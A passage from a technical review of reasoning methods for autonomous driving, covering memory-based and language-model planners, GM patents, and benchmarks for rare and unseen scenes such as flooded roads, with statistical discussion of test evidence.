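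The modules run at different speeds. Each prediction carries a time stamp, and a decider can ignore a prediction that is too old compared with the latest data about the car. This prevents the car from acting on outdated predictions, but a slow module might then have no influence in an emergency, when its contribution could matter most.

*Reasoning System for Sensemaking in Autonomous Driving* (2020) applies the same framework to a pedestrian crossing where trucks have stopped. No pedestrian is visible, so the other hypothesizers may predict that the car should keep its speed. The logical module has a rule that vehicles must stop when a pedestrian is on the crossing. The module applies this rule backwards to infer a hidden pedestrian from the stopped trucks, then forwards to conclude that the car must stop too. The trucks may have stopped for another reason, but slowing down would usually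 do little harm.

The resolver could still discard that inference. Suppose it assigns a 30% chance to a hidden pedestrian and 70% to an empty crossing. If it passes on only the more likely possibility, the deciders plan for an empty crossing. Under the expected-loss rule, a 30% chance of hitting someone would easily justify stopping, but the deciders can't apply the rule because they never receive that possibility.

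General Motors (GM) holds a patent that uses memory for this selection, *System for extending functionality of hypotheses generated by symbolic/logic-based reasoning systems* (Choe, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023, US patent 11810006). A reasoning engine infers several possible scenarios from the car's surroundings. An episodic memory, which acts as a case base, determines the historical likelihood of each scenario, and a resolver uses these likelihoods to select one.

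The simplest way to estimate a historical likelihood is to count past cases. Suppose traffic has stopped ahead on a wet road, and the reasoning engine infers that there may be a queue at a light, a breakdown or a washed-out road. If the memory holds 70 queues, 30 breakdowns and no washed-out roads, the weights are 70%, 30% and 0%. The resolver then discards the washed-out road, although the reasoning engine correctly identified it as a possibility. A combination like this can therefore do worse in an unfamiliar situation than the reasoning engine alone.

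A common correction is to add one to every count, which makes the counts 71, 31 and 1 out of 103 and gives the washed-out road a weight of about 1%. This doesn't change the decision if the resolver still selects only the most likely scenario. If the planner multiplies each scenario's loss by its weight, and stopping has a loss of 4, the car should stop when the loss from a washed-out road is more than 4 × 103 = 412 (ignoring losses from the other two scenarios). The new scenario affects the decision only if its weight is above zero and the planner takes its severity into account.

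Another patent held by GM describes a system that stores a risk as well as a likelihood for each remembered event. This would help with rare dangers that the fleet has encountered at least once. If a scenario has no exact precedent, the system could merge partial matches, as in the patent *Hyperassociation in episode memory* (Bhattacharyya, Cho and Daily, 2022). As patents, both describe designs rather than results.

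### Does memory help a language model drive?

Researchers have built and tested simpler combinations around language models, mostly in simulation. DiLu, an early example, had a language model reason about a highway scene, reflect on its mistakes and store the lessons for later retrieval. LeapAD extended this approach. Agent-Driver kept commonsense knowledge and driving experience in separate memories. *AgentsCoDriver* (2024) added a memory for lessons from mistakes, and its developers wrote some of the entries by hand.

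These systems often appeared to benefit from memory. In *LimSim++* (2024), an agent using GPT-3.5 had a driving score 37.8% higher with memory than without, and it completed every test route. In one scene, the agent without memory wrongly stopped at a junction with no traffic lights, while the agent with memory drove through.

In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested such gains more strictly by changing only the memory and keeping the simulator, prompt and planning procedure fixed. Most of the important comparisons used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. The table shows the share of 100 simulated merges that ended without a collision.

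| What guided the car | No collision |
|---|---|
| Language model without memory | 51% |
| With memories retrieved as in DiLu | 67% |
| With irrelevant text of matching length | 80% |
| With a one-line instruction to be cautious | 98% |
| No language model, always slow down | 98% |

Memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points on average when Jia and Li tested it with ten different sets of stored cases, each from eight practice drives. It did significantly worse than no memory with five of the sets and better with only one. That one is the set used in the table, which is why memory seems to help if one compares only the first two rows.

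In the table, the irrelevant text did better than the memories, so even a real improvement after adding cases to a prompt may have nothing to do with the content of the cases. The last two rows show that avoiding collisions in this test mainly required caution. Jia and Li also condensed the practice drives into a short rulebook. With the first five sets of drives, the rulebook scored 97% or 98%, but with five new sets its scores ranged from 3% to 98%. When they counted only runs that were also reasonably fast, its best results disappeared.

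The study used its own version of DiLu, so it doesn't show that the published system has these problems. Small programming differences mattered, since a faulty earlier version scored 37.5% instead of 67%. Newer language models may also make better use of past cases. Still, repeating a test with different stored cases takes few resources in simulation, and the LimSim++ result is hard to interpret without that check.

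### XMind and the second decision

*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines all three methods and limits when memory can influence the decision. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without further training. The model can choose to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or continue as before.

The system prepares its cases offline. After a simulated crash or close call, it returns to a saved moment before the danger and tries every available action under four traffic conditions, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently. In each condition, it tries two ways of continuing the drive, up to a total of four seconds. An action counts as recoverable if, in every condition, at least one continuation avoids a collision. It counts as uncertain if both continuations fail in exactly one condition, and as dangerous if both fail in two or more.

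XMind stores the moment only if at least one action was recoverable and at least one was dangerous. The stored case therefore includes evidence about actions the car didn't take, which ordinary recordings lack. It also includes a preferred action, the recoverable one with the best balance of progress and risk.

On the road, the language model first makes a decision from its general knowledge and the recent traffic. If a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, the system retrieves the best-matching case. The first decision stands if there is no match or if the case's preferred action is the same. Otherwise, the model receives the stored evidence and decides again. A retrieved case therefore can't directly replace the model's decision, and a poorly matched case has no effect if its preferred action is the same as the model's.

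Guo and colleagues tested XMind in the same highway simulator that Jia and Li used, with 90 runs in each of three traffic settings. XMind completed between 83.3% and 93.3% of the runs without a collision. On average, this was 6.6 percentage points more than a strong competing system, or about six more runs per setting. Its decisions also carried less risk in an open-loop test on recordings of dangerous real traffic.

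The researchers removed parts in turn to test what each one added (an ablation). They report complementary benefits from the memory of recent traffic, the retrieval method and the counterfactual tests. But removing a memory also shortens the prompt, so an ablation is more convincing if irrelevant text of the same length replaces the memory, as in Jia and Li's work.

The test for a recoverable action is also lenient. An action might leave two ways to continue, one that works only if the car ahead brakes and another that works only if it doesn't. That action would pass, even though the autonomous vehicle has to commit to one of them without knowing what the other driver will do.

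XMind shows that the three methods can work together in dense traffic, but it would be little help in a flood. Retrieval begins only when another vehicle poses a risk, so on an empty flooded road the system would never search its memory. The altered simulations also change only the traffic. To prepare a vehicle for floods, they would have to vary the water depth, as in the HYPO example.

### Pairing a slow reasoner with a fast planner

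According to *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026), an article by GM's director of AI research, the company is developing a pair of models to compensate for the slowness of large ones. A large vision-language-action model runs at a low frequency and makes judgements such as whether an object on the road is a branch or a cinder block. A smaller model steers and brakes at a high frequency. Snyder writes that such models can recognise that a police officer's gesture overrides a red light, but gives no test results for the pair.

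GM uses a simplified simulator called Boxworld to train a model in driving tactics. Boxworld runs 50,000 times faster than real time because it leaves out details such as puddles and potholes. GM then uses that model to train a second one, which receives realistic sensor data. According to Snyder, half an hour of this training can replace 12 hours of learning by trial and error. Boxworld makes sense for learning when to merge, but the first model can't learn there how to respond to water, including floods, so the car has to learn that elsewhere.

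One of GM's models can add weather to recorded scenes, for example by turning a clear day into a rainy night while keeping the road layout. Another generated snowy scenes without having trained on images of snow. These images may help the car recognise a wet or snowy road, but they won't teach it how the tyres respond unless the simulator also changes the grip.

GM also adds a component that estimates when the model doesn't understand a scene. Snyder describes it mainly as a way to find confusing examples for further training, but the fast model could also use its signal to slow down while the large model works.

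PlusAI (2025), a developer of self-driving trucks, has a similar pair called Reflex and Reasoning. Before deployment, the company tests each version of Reasoning in simulation and on recorded drives, and logs its proposals without letting them influence the vehicle. This can safely reveal bad proposals, but it is only an open-loop test.

### The flooded road through a complete design

The following illustrative design combines these parts for the flooded road. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes a world model that can handle deep water.

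A car is travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph) when it detects water across its lane 90 metres ahead. The depth is unknown, and no vehicle is close behind. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, the car could stop in 54 metres, which leaves 36 metres to spare. At its current speed, it would use up those 36 metres in two seconds.

The fast planner therefore starts braking before any of the slower parts has produced an answer. While the car brakes at this rate, its distance to the water and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the spare distance stays at 36 metres. The car would take longer to cover those 36 metres at a lower speed.

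| Speed the car slows to | Time spent slowing | Time it can hold that speed | Total time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s (no braking) | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| 12 m/s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s |
| 6 m/s | 4 s | 6 s | 10 s |

SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds per decision, which is too slow if the car keeps its speed but fast enough if it slows to 12 metres per second. Alpamayo 1.5 with marked objects took 6.24 seconds, so the car would have to slow further. If another vehicle is close behind, the car might have to brake less and decide sooner.

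In the first fraction of a second, the case base returns the most similar case in which a car crossed safely, the most similar case in which crossing went wrong, and any record of a dip at this location. To save time on the road, engineers have already varied the depth in the stored cases and simulated the results, so each case includes the depth at which crossing becomes unsafe, here 25 centimetres.

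The commonsense reasoner then only has to estimate the probability that the water is deeper than 25 centimetres, not decide what the car should do. It uses evidence such as the dip, the rain, whether the kerb is visible and how the water is affecting other cars. Suppose it returns 10% after three seconds. The fast planner checks the time stamp and confirms that the scene hasn't changed.

Next, the planner compares the actions, using the losses from the earlier flood example. Creeping up to the water has the lowest expected loss (1.4, against 4 for stopping and 10 for driving on), so the ego vehicle creeps forward. If a similar car then crosses safely in the same lane, the probability of deep water might fall to 0.5%. Driving on would then have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1.02 for creeping, so the ego vehicle could follow.

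Whatever the other reasoning concludes, a written rule keeps the car out of the water unless there is positive evidence that the depth is below the limit, such as another car crossing safely. This protects the car if the estimated probability is too low, which is a real risk when the estimate comes from a language model. The next table shows how the system would resolve disagreements.

| Situation | Response |
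|---|---|
| The closest cases favour crossing, but the commonsense reasoner estimates a high risk | Keep slowing and look for evidence of the depth |
| The commonsense reasoner favours crossing, but the world model predicts that the car will float | Stop before the water |
| Every method favours crossing, but nothing indicates the depth | The rule blocks crossing |
| The slow reasoner hasn't answered when the spare distance runs out | Stop before the water, or turn off if there is a clear side road |
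| An officer waves the car towards the water | Treat the signal as permission to pass a red light, not as proof of the depth, and ask a person for help |

Any one method can make the car slow down, but the car enters the water only if none of them flags a danger. By the earlier arithmetic, this catches more dangers than a vote but causes more needless interventions. The design limits the harm by starting with a mild intervention, since slowing from 18 to 12 metres per second is much less disruptive than stopping in the lane. The car would still sometimes block a passable road, as the Waymo did on Oak Street.

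The car also has to remember the water if a lorry hides it, as it would an officer's signal. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes a model that writes short notes as it drives and adds them to its later input. A note about water beyond the lorry could keep the car slow until it has a clear view.

None of these safeguards works if perception labels the flood as an ordinary wet road, because every method then starts from the same mistake and none detects it. Qiu and colleagues suggest routing cars around places with a record of flooding whenever heavy rain is forecast, which doesn't depend on detecting the water. Like Waymo's weather restrictions, this could miss flooding from a burst main, and it would also miss a road that had never flooded before.

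## Tests that compare planners on rare and unseen scenes

Developers usually choose their own test scenes, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark gives every planner the same scenes and scoring rules. How well it tests planners on unfamiliar situations depends on whether its scenes are only rare or also missing from the planners' training data.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

WOD-E2E is a public set of 4,021 recorded driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo chose them. Programs searched the company's driving logs for events in categories such as construction, cut-ins, cyclists and debris. In a sample of 6.39 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, which leaves 0.03% of all driving. (The competition page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives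 0.003%, which doesn't fit this arithmetic.)

The search criteria include flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic around roadworks. But floods are in the same category as animals and fallen furniture, so the published scores don't show how well a planner handles floods in particular.

These rare scenes also appear in the training data. Waymo provides 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation, and holds out 1,505 for testing, all drawn from the same search. Some cities appear only in the test set, so a few of the places are new even if the kinds of event aren't.

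The test is open-loop. A planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight on), and outputs a path for the next five seconds. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating the sensors realistically would take too much computing power.

### How human raters score a path

For each scene, raters pick three paths from about a dozen that a prediction model has suggested, and score each out of 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

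A planner's path earns the same mark as a rated path if the two are close enough after three and five seconds. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance at five seconds is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres to the side. Outside the tolerance, the score drops quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here s is the rated path's mark, and r is the planner's distance from that path divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction gives the larger result. If the rated path has a mark of 8 and the planner's path ends 9 metres too far along, r is 9 ÷ 7.2 = 1.25 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.25 = 4.5. The benchmark takes the score of the best match at each of the two times, averages the two scores, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

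A planner can therefore swerve where the driver braked and still score well. But the tolerance is loose at the edge of a flood. If the best path stops 5 metres short of the water, a path that ends 6 metres farther on, with the front of the car in the water, can get the same score.

Averages also hide failures. A planner could average 8.1 by scoring about 8 in every scene, or by scoring 9 in 82% of scenes and the minimum score of 4 in the other 18%.

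Waymo checked the raters' marks against a simulator in which other road users react. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), the path the raters marked highest was also the best by the simulator's measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recording. This supports the raters' judgement but doesn't test the tolerance, because the simulated car apparently followed the rated paths themselves.

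In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare planners' paths with the recorded expert paths in 151 of the validation scenes and look for 32 kinds of added threat. The annotators found at least one in 65% of the paths from Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model that the researchers had to reimplement, and in 51% of the paths from RAP, an older kind of end-to-end planner. Even among paths in the highest band of rater scores, 40% added a threat.

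Annotators flagged threats of collision in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's, and problems of general driving quality in about 30% of both. These aren't crash rates, since the annotators had instructions to flag anything plausible and many of the faults were mild. Poutine's paths were closer on average to the recorded path but had more threats of collision, so distance from the recorded path was a poor guide to safety.

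### The leading scores on Waymo's test

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report that their system's score of 8.135 was the highest published as of October 2026. Their system adds a small controller to Alpamayo 1.5, which they did not retrain. At each of the ten steps in which the model refines its path, the controller sets how strongly the written reasoning affects the result, from no influence to double the usual influence.

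*DriveMA* (2026), a vision-language-action model that names a simple manoeuvre before giving the path, scored 8.079. RAP scored 8.043, and the planner in *SUV* (2026), which generates video of the future scene, scored 7.94. DriveMA, the best system with written reasoning, leads RAP by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 4 to 10. The scores are averages over 11 categories. On the hardest category, a hand-picked group called Spotlight, the smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.25, compared with 8.06 overall.

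How a model is adapted to a dataset can matter more than the choice of planner. In Bao and colleagues' test, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 6.66 on Waymo scenes after further training on the dataset. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged but converted Waymo's images to the camera layout it was trained on and adapted the model's paths to Waymo's vehicle. It then scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes, even without the controller. The two tests used different sets of scenes, but the 1.6-point gap is far larger than any between the leading planners.

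Seo and Joa also ran closed-loop tests in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 252 of 300 scenes with its reasoning text, 243 with the text removed, and 262 with the controller. Each version drove each scene once, so gaps of nine or ten scenes could plausibly be due to chance.

### interPlan: ordinary recordings with obstacles added

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark. They took scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving with its own simulator, and added cones, parked cars, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers or a destination that requires changing lanes. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The planners receive the exact positions of all objects, so their scores don't depend on perception.

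The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving. Some of the altered scenes were probably new to them, since recordings rarely if ever contain cars that have just collided. Others, such as a car parked partly in the lane, were probably rare but not new.

The strongest existing planner was PDM-Closed, which combines written rules with hypothetical reasoning about several paths along its lane. It scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenes and 42 on interPlan. On interPlan, the best learned planners scored 25, and GPT-3.5 scored 22 when it planned the path itself, even after training on nuPlan scenes.

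Hallgarten and colleagues then let a language model choose the manoeuvre and had PDM-Closed plan the path. This raised the score from 42 to 53 with a small Llama model but lowered it to 40 with GPT-3.5. Both models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could add.

Adding a language model to PDM-Closed also did not fix its weakness in the jaywalking scenes. PDM-Closed alone scored 48 in these scenes, while a simpler rule-based planner scored 66. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead, which in two of the scenes was too late to avoid the pedestrian. The score stayed at 48 with every language model the researchers used.

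A planner can also get a respectable score while failing the task completely. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it didn't reach the right lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenes. It still scored 62 on them because it drove smoothly and hit nothing.

### Fail2Drive: scenes barred from training

CARNOVEL tested planners on road features missing from their training town, but most later benchmarks in the CARLA simulator reuse the kinds of scene that planners train on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces 17 new kinds of scene for CARLA and bars developers from training on them. Its closed-loop test has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA event and the other a changed version, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of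 the change.

Planners may use models pretrained on general text and images. A crocodile on the road may therefore be absent from a planner's driving data even though its language model was pretrained on text about crocodiles, and commonsense knowledge ought to help in such cases.

The success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original values. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. TransFuser++, which uses lidar and has no language model, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. General pretraining didn't prevent SimLingo's drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model because SimLingo drives with only a single front camera.

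The size of the drop depended on what the new scene required. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into one figure, which fell by an average of 7% for the four strongest planners when they had to slow down for something that looked different, and by 54% when they had to do something unusual, such as wait at a completely blocked road. PlanT 2.0's score fell by nearly 70% on the blocked roads, even though it receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so faulty perception can't explain the failure. The same planner handled a set of roadworks perfectly with traffic cones and failed every time without them.

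SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs in which people were walking along its lane, and its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The planners generally kept following the lane when they should have used a fallback.

A rule-based planner succeeded on 95.3% of the new routes, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover these scenes, and it too receives exact information from the simulator. Its score confirms that the scenes are solvable but does not measure how well such a planner handles scenes its rules were not written for.

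A test can use realistic traffic without including new events. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds 800 real traffic scenarios from 15 junctions in the CARLA simulator, but the other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to the ego vehicle.

### The results side by side

Blank cells mean the benchmark papers give no result. The WOD-E2E scores run from 4 to 10 and the interPlan scores from 0 to 100. The last column shows the percentage of routes completed successfully, first with familiar events and then with new ones.

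| Planner | Kind of reasoning | WOD-E2E (rare, open-loop) | interPlan (rare or new, closed-loop) | Fail2Drive (new, closed-loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | Learned commonsense, in text | 8.135 | | |
| DriveMA (4B) | Learned commonsense, names a manoeuvre | 8.079 | | |
| RAP | None explicit | 8.043 | | |
| SUV | Predicts future video | 7.94 | | |
| Llama-7B with PDM-Closed | Learned commonsense, rules and prediction | | 53 | |
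| PDM-Closed | Rules and prediction | | 42 | |
| DTPP | Learned scoring of predicted paths | | 25 | |
| GPT-3.5 alone | Learned commonsense, in text | | 22 | |
| Urban Driver | None explicit | | 4 | |
| TransFuser++ | None explicit | | | 78.5 → 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | None explicit | | | 85.0 → 58.0 |
| SimLingo | Learned commonsense, in text | | | 79.3 → 55.0 |
| Rule-based planner extended for the test | Rules | | | 97.0 → 95.3 |
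| Any case-based planner | Past cases | | | |

No planner has a score in more than one column, so we can't use the table to rank the kinds of reasoning. On interPlan, planners that compared several predicted paths did better than those that output a single path directly. The bottom row is empty because none of these comparisons included case-based reasoning. Gan and colleagues compared models with and without past cases, but on familiar kinds of near miss.

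### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A planner can match recorded driving without using its cameras. Xu and colleagues mention studies in which simply extending the car's past motion gave strong results on nuScenes, much as a camera-free network did in the OmniDrive comparison.

Waymo's benchmark may have a similar problem. Raters choose a moment when the recorded car has typically just begun to react, so its recent motion can already include the first braking. If a car travelling at 12 metres per second has started to brake at 3 metres per second squared, a program that ignores the images and keeps braking at that rate will stop after four seconds and 24 metres, perhaps where the driver stopped for a flood. The route command can also reveal the answer, because Waymo derives it from where the car went over the next ten seconds. If the driver turned off to avoid the water, the command may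 already be "left". Running each planner with its images removed, as DriveBench does for questions, would show how much of its score comes from these clues.

Test scenes can also end up in training data. Waymo hides the last eight seconds of each test scene and accepts six submissions every 30 days, but it lets developers train on any public dataset. Seo and Joa trained their controller on 120 of the published validation scenes and tested it on the other 358, which is sound practice. But a later model trained on all public data would have seen all 478 scenes, so a high validation score would be little evidence that it handles unseen scenes well.

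interPlan's scenes have been public since 2024, and Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, still used the benchmark two years later. The scenes come without correct paths to imitate, but a planner that learns by trial and error could practise on them. Fail2Drive's ban on training depends on developers obeying it, since its scenes are public as well. Sun and colleagues plan to keep their test set closed and to change it over time, which is safer but means that outsiders can't inspect the scenes.

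### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a planner fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

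A hundred clean trials therefore still allow a failure rate of 3%. If one trip in 1,000 included such a scene, a fleet making half a million trips a week would meet 500 of them and could fail in 15. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a single failure in 100 raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%. With only ten scenes, the number interPlan has of each type, even a perfect record allows a failure rate of 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because the approximation is less accurate for so few trials.)

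Gerstenecker and colleagues drove every route three times, but three runs past the same blocked road provide less evidence than runs through three independent scenes. If success depended only on the kind of scene, a perfect record on all 100 new routes would count as 17 trials, one for each kind, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 16%.

The calculation also assumes that future scenes come from the same source as the tested ones, but nobody can draw a random sample of situations that nobody has recorded or thought of. If 10% of the difficult scenes a fleet will meet are of unknown kinds, a hundred trials without a failure on known kinds put an upper bound of 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7% on the overall failure rate, because the planner might fail in every unknown scene. Another thousand such trials on known kinds would not reduce the 10%.

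Engineers can use a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing to estimate how often new kinds of rare event will occur. Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 rare events, and 50 of them are the only one of their kind. Whichever event came last would have been new to the fleet only if it was one of those 50, so about 5% of the next rare events should be of new kinds. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new city or type of vehicle can make it inaccurate. It also doesn't measure how the planner would respond.

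### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares the three kinds of reasoning, alone and combined, on scenes that are new to every system. To run such a test, researchers would need to choose which kinds of event to withhold, such as floods or hand signals, before building the systems. Withholding only some flood recordings isn't enough, because a planner could still learn from the others.

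The researchers would remove those kinds of events from the case base and the driving data. The people who write the rules wouldn't know what the test contains. The planner's world model wouldn't cover the events either, but the simulator that runs the test must reproduce them accurately. For a flood, the planner's model would lack buoyancy, while the test simulator would include it and ideally be checked against a real car on a flooded test track.

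The hardest part of making sure a test event is new to the planner is the language model, which was probably trained on text about events such as floods. One solution is to train two versions of the model, one with texts and images of the event and one without. Another is to invent situations that have never occurred, though these may be less relevant to real roads.

Switching each of the three methods on or off gives eight systems to compare, including a basic planner with none of them. All eight need the same perception, fallback and time limit, and the simulator must keep running while a model computes. Two controls from earlier studies, random cases in place of similar ones and irrelevant text of the same length, would help identify the cause of any gain. Including familiar versions of each scene, as in Fail2Drive, would reveal needless stops.

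For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, the test would need about 430 independent scenes per system if each system drove different ones. Giving all eight systems the same scenes usually reduces that number and also shows which errors they share. A second round could restore information about the event to one source at a time, for instance by adding a single written rule about floods while the case base, the language model and the world model still have no information about them. If the full combination then avoided the water and the systems without rules didn't, the rule would have made up for what the other methods lacked.
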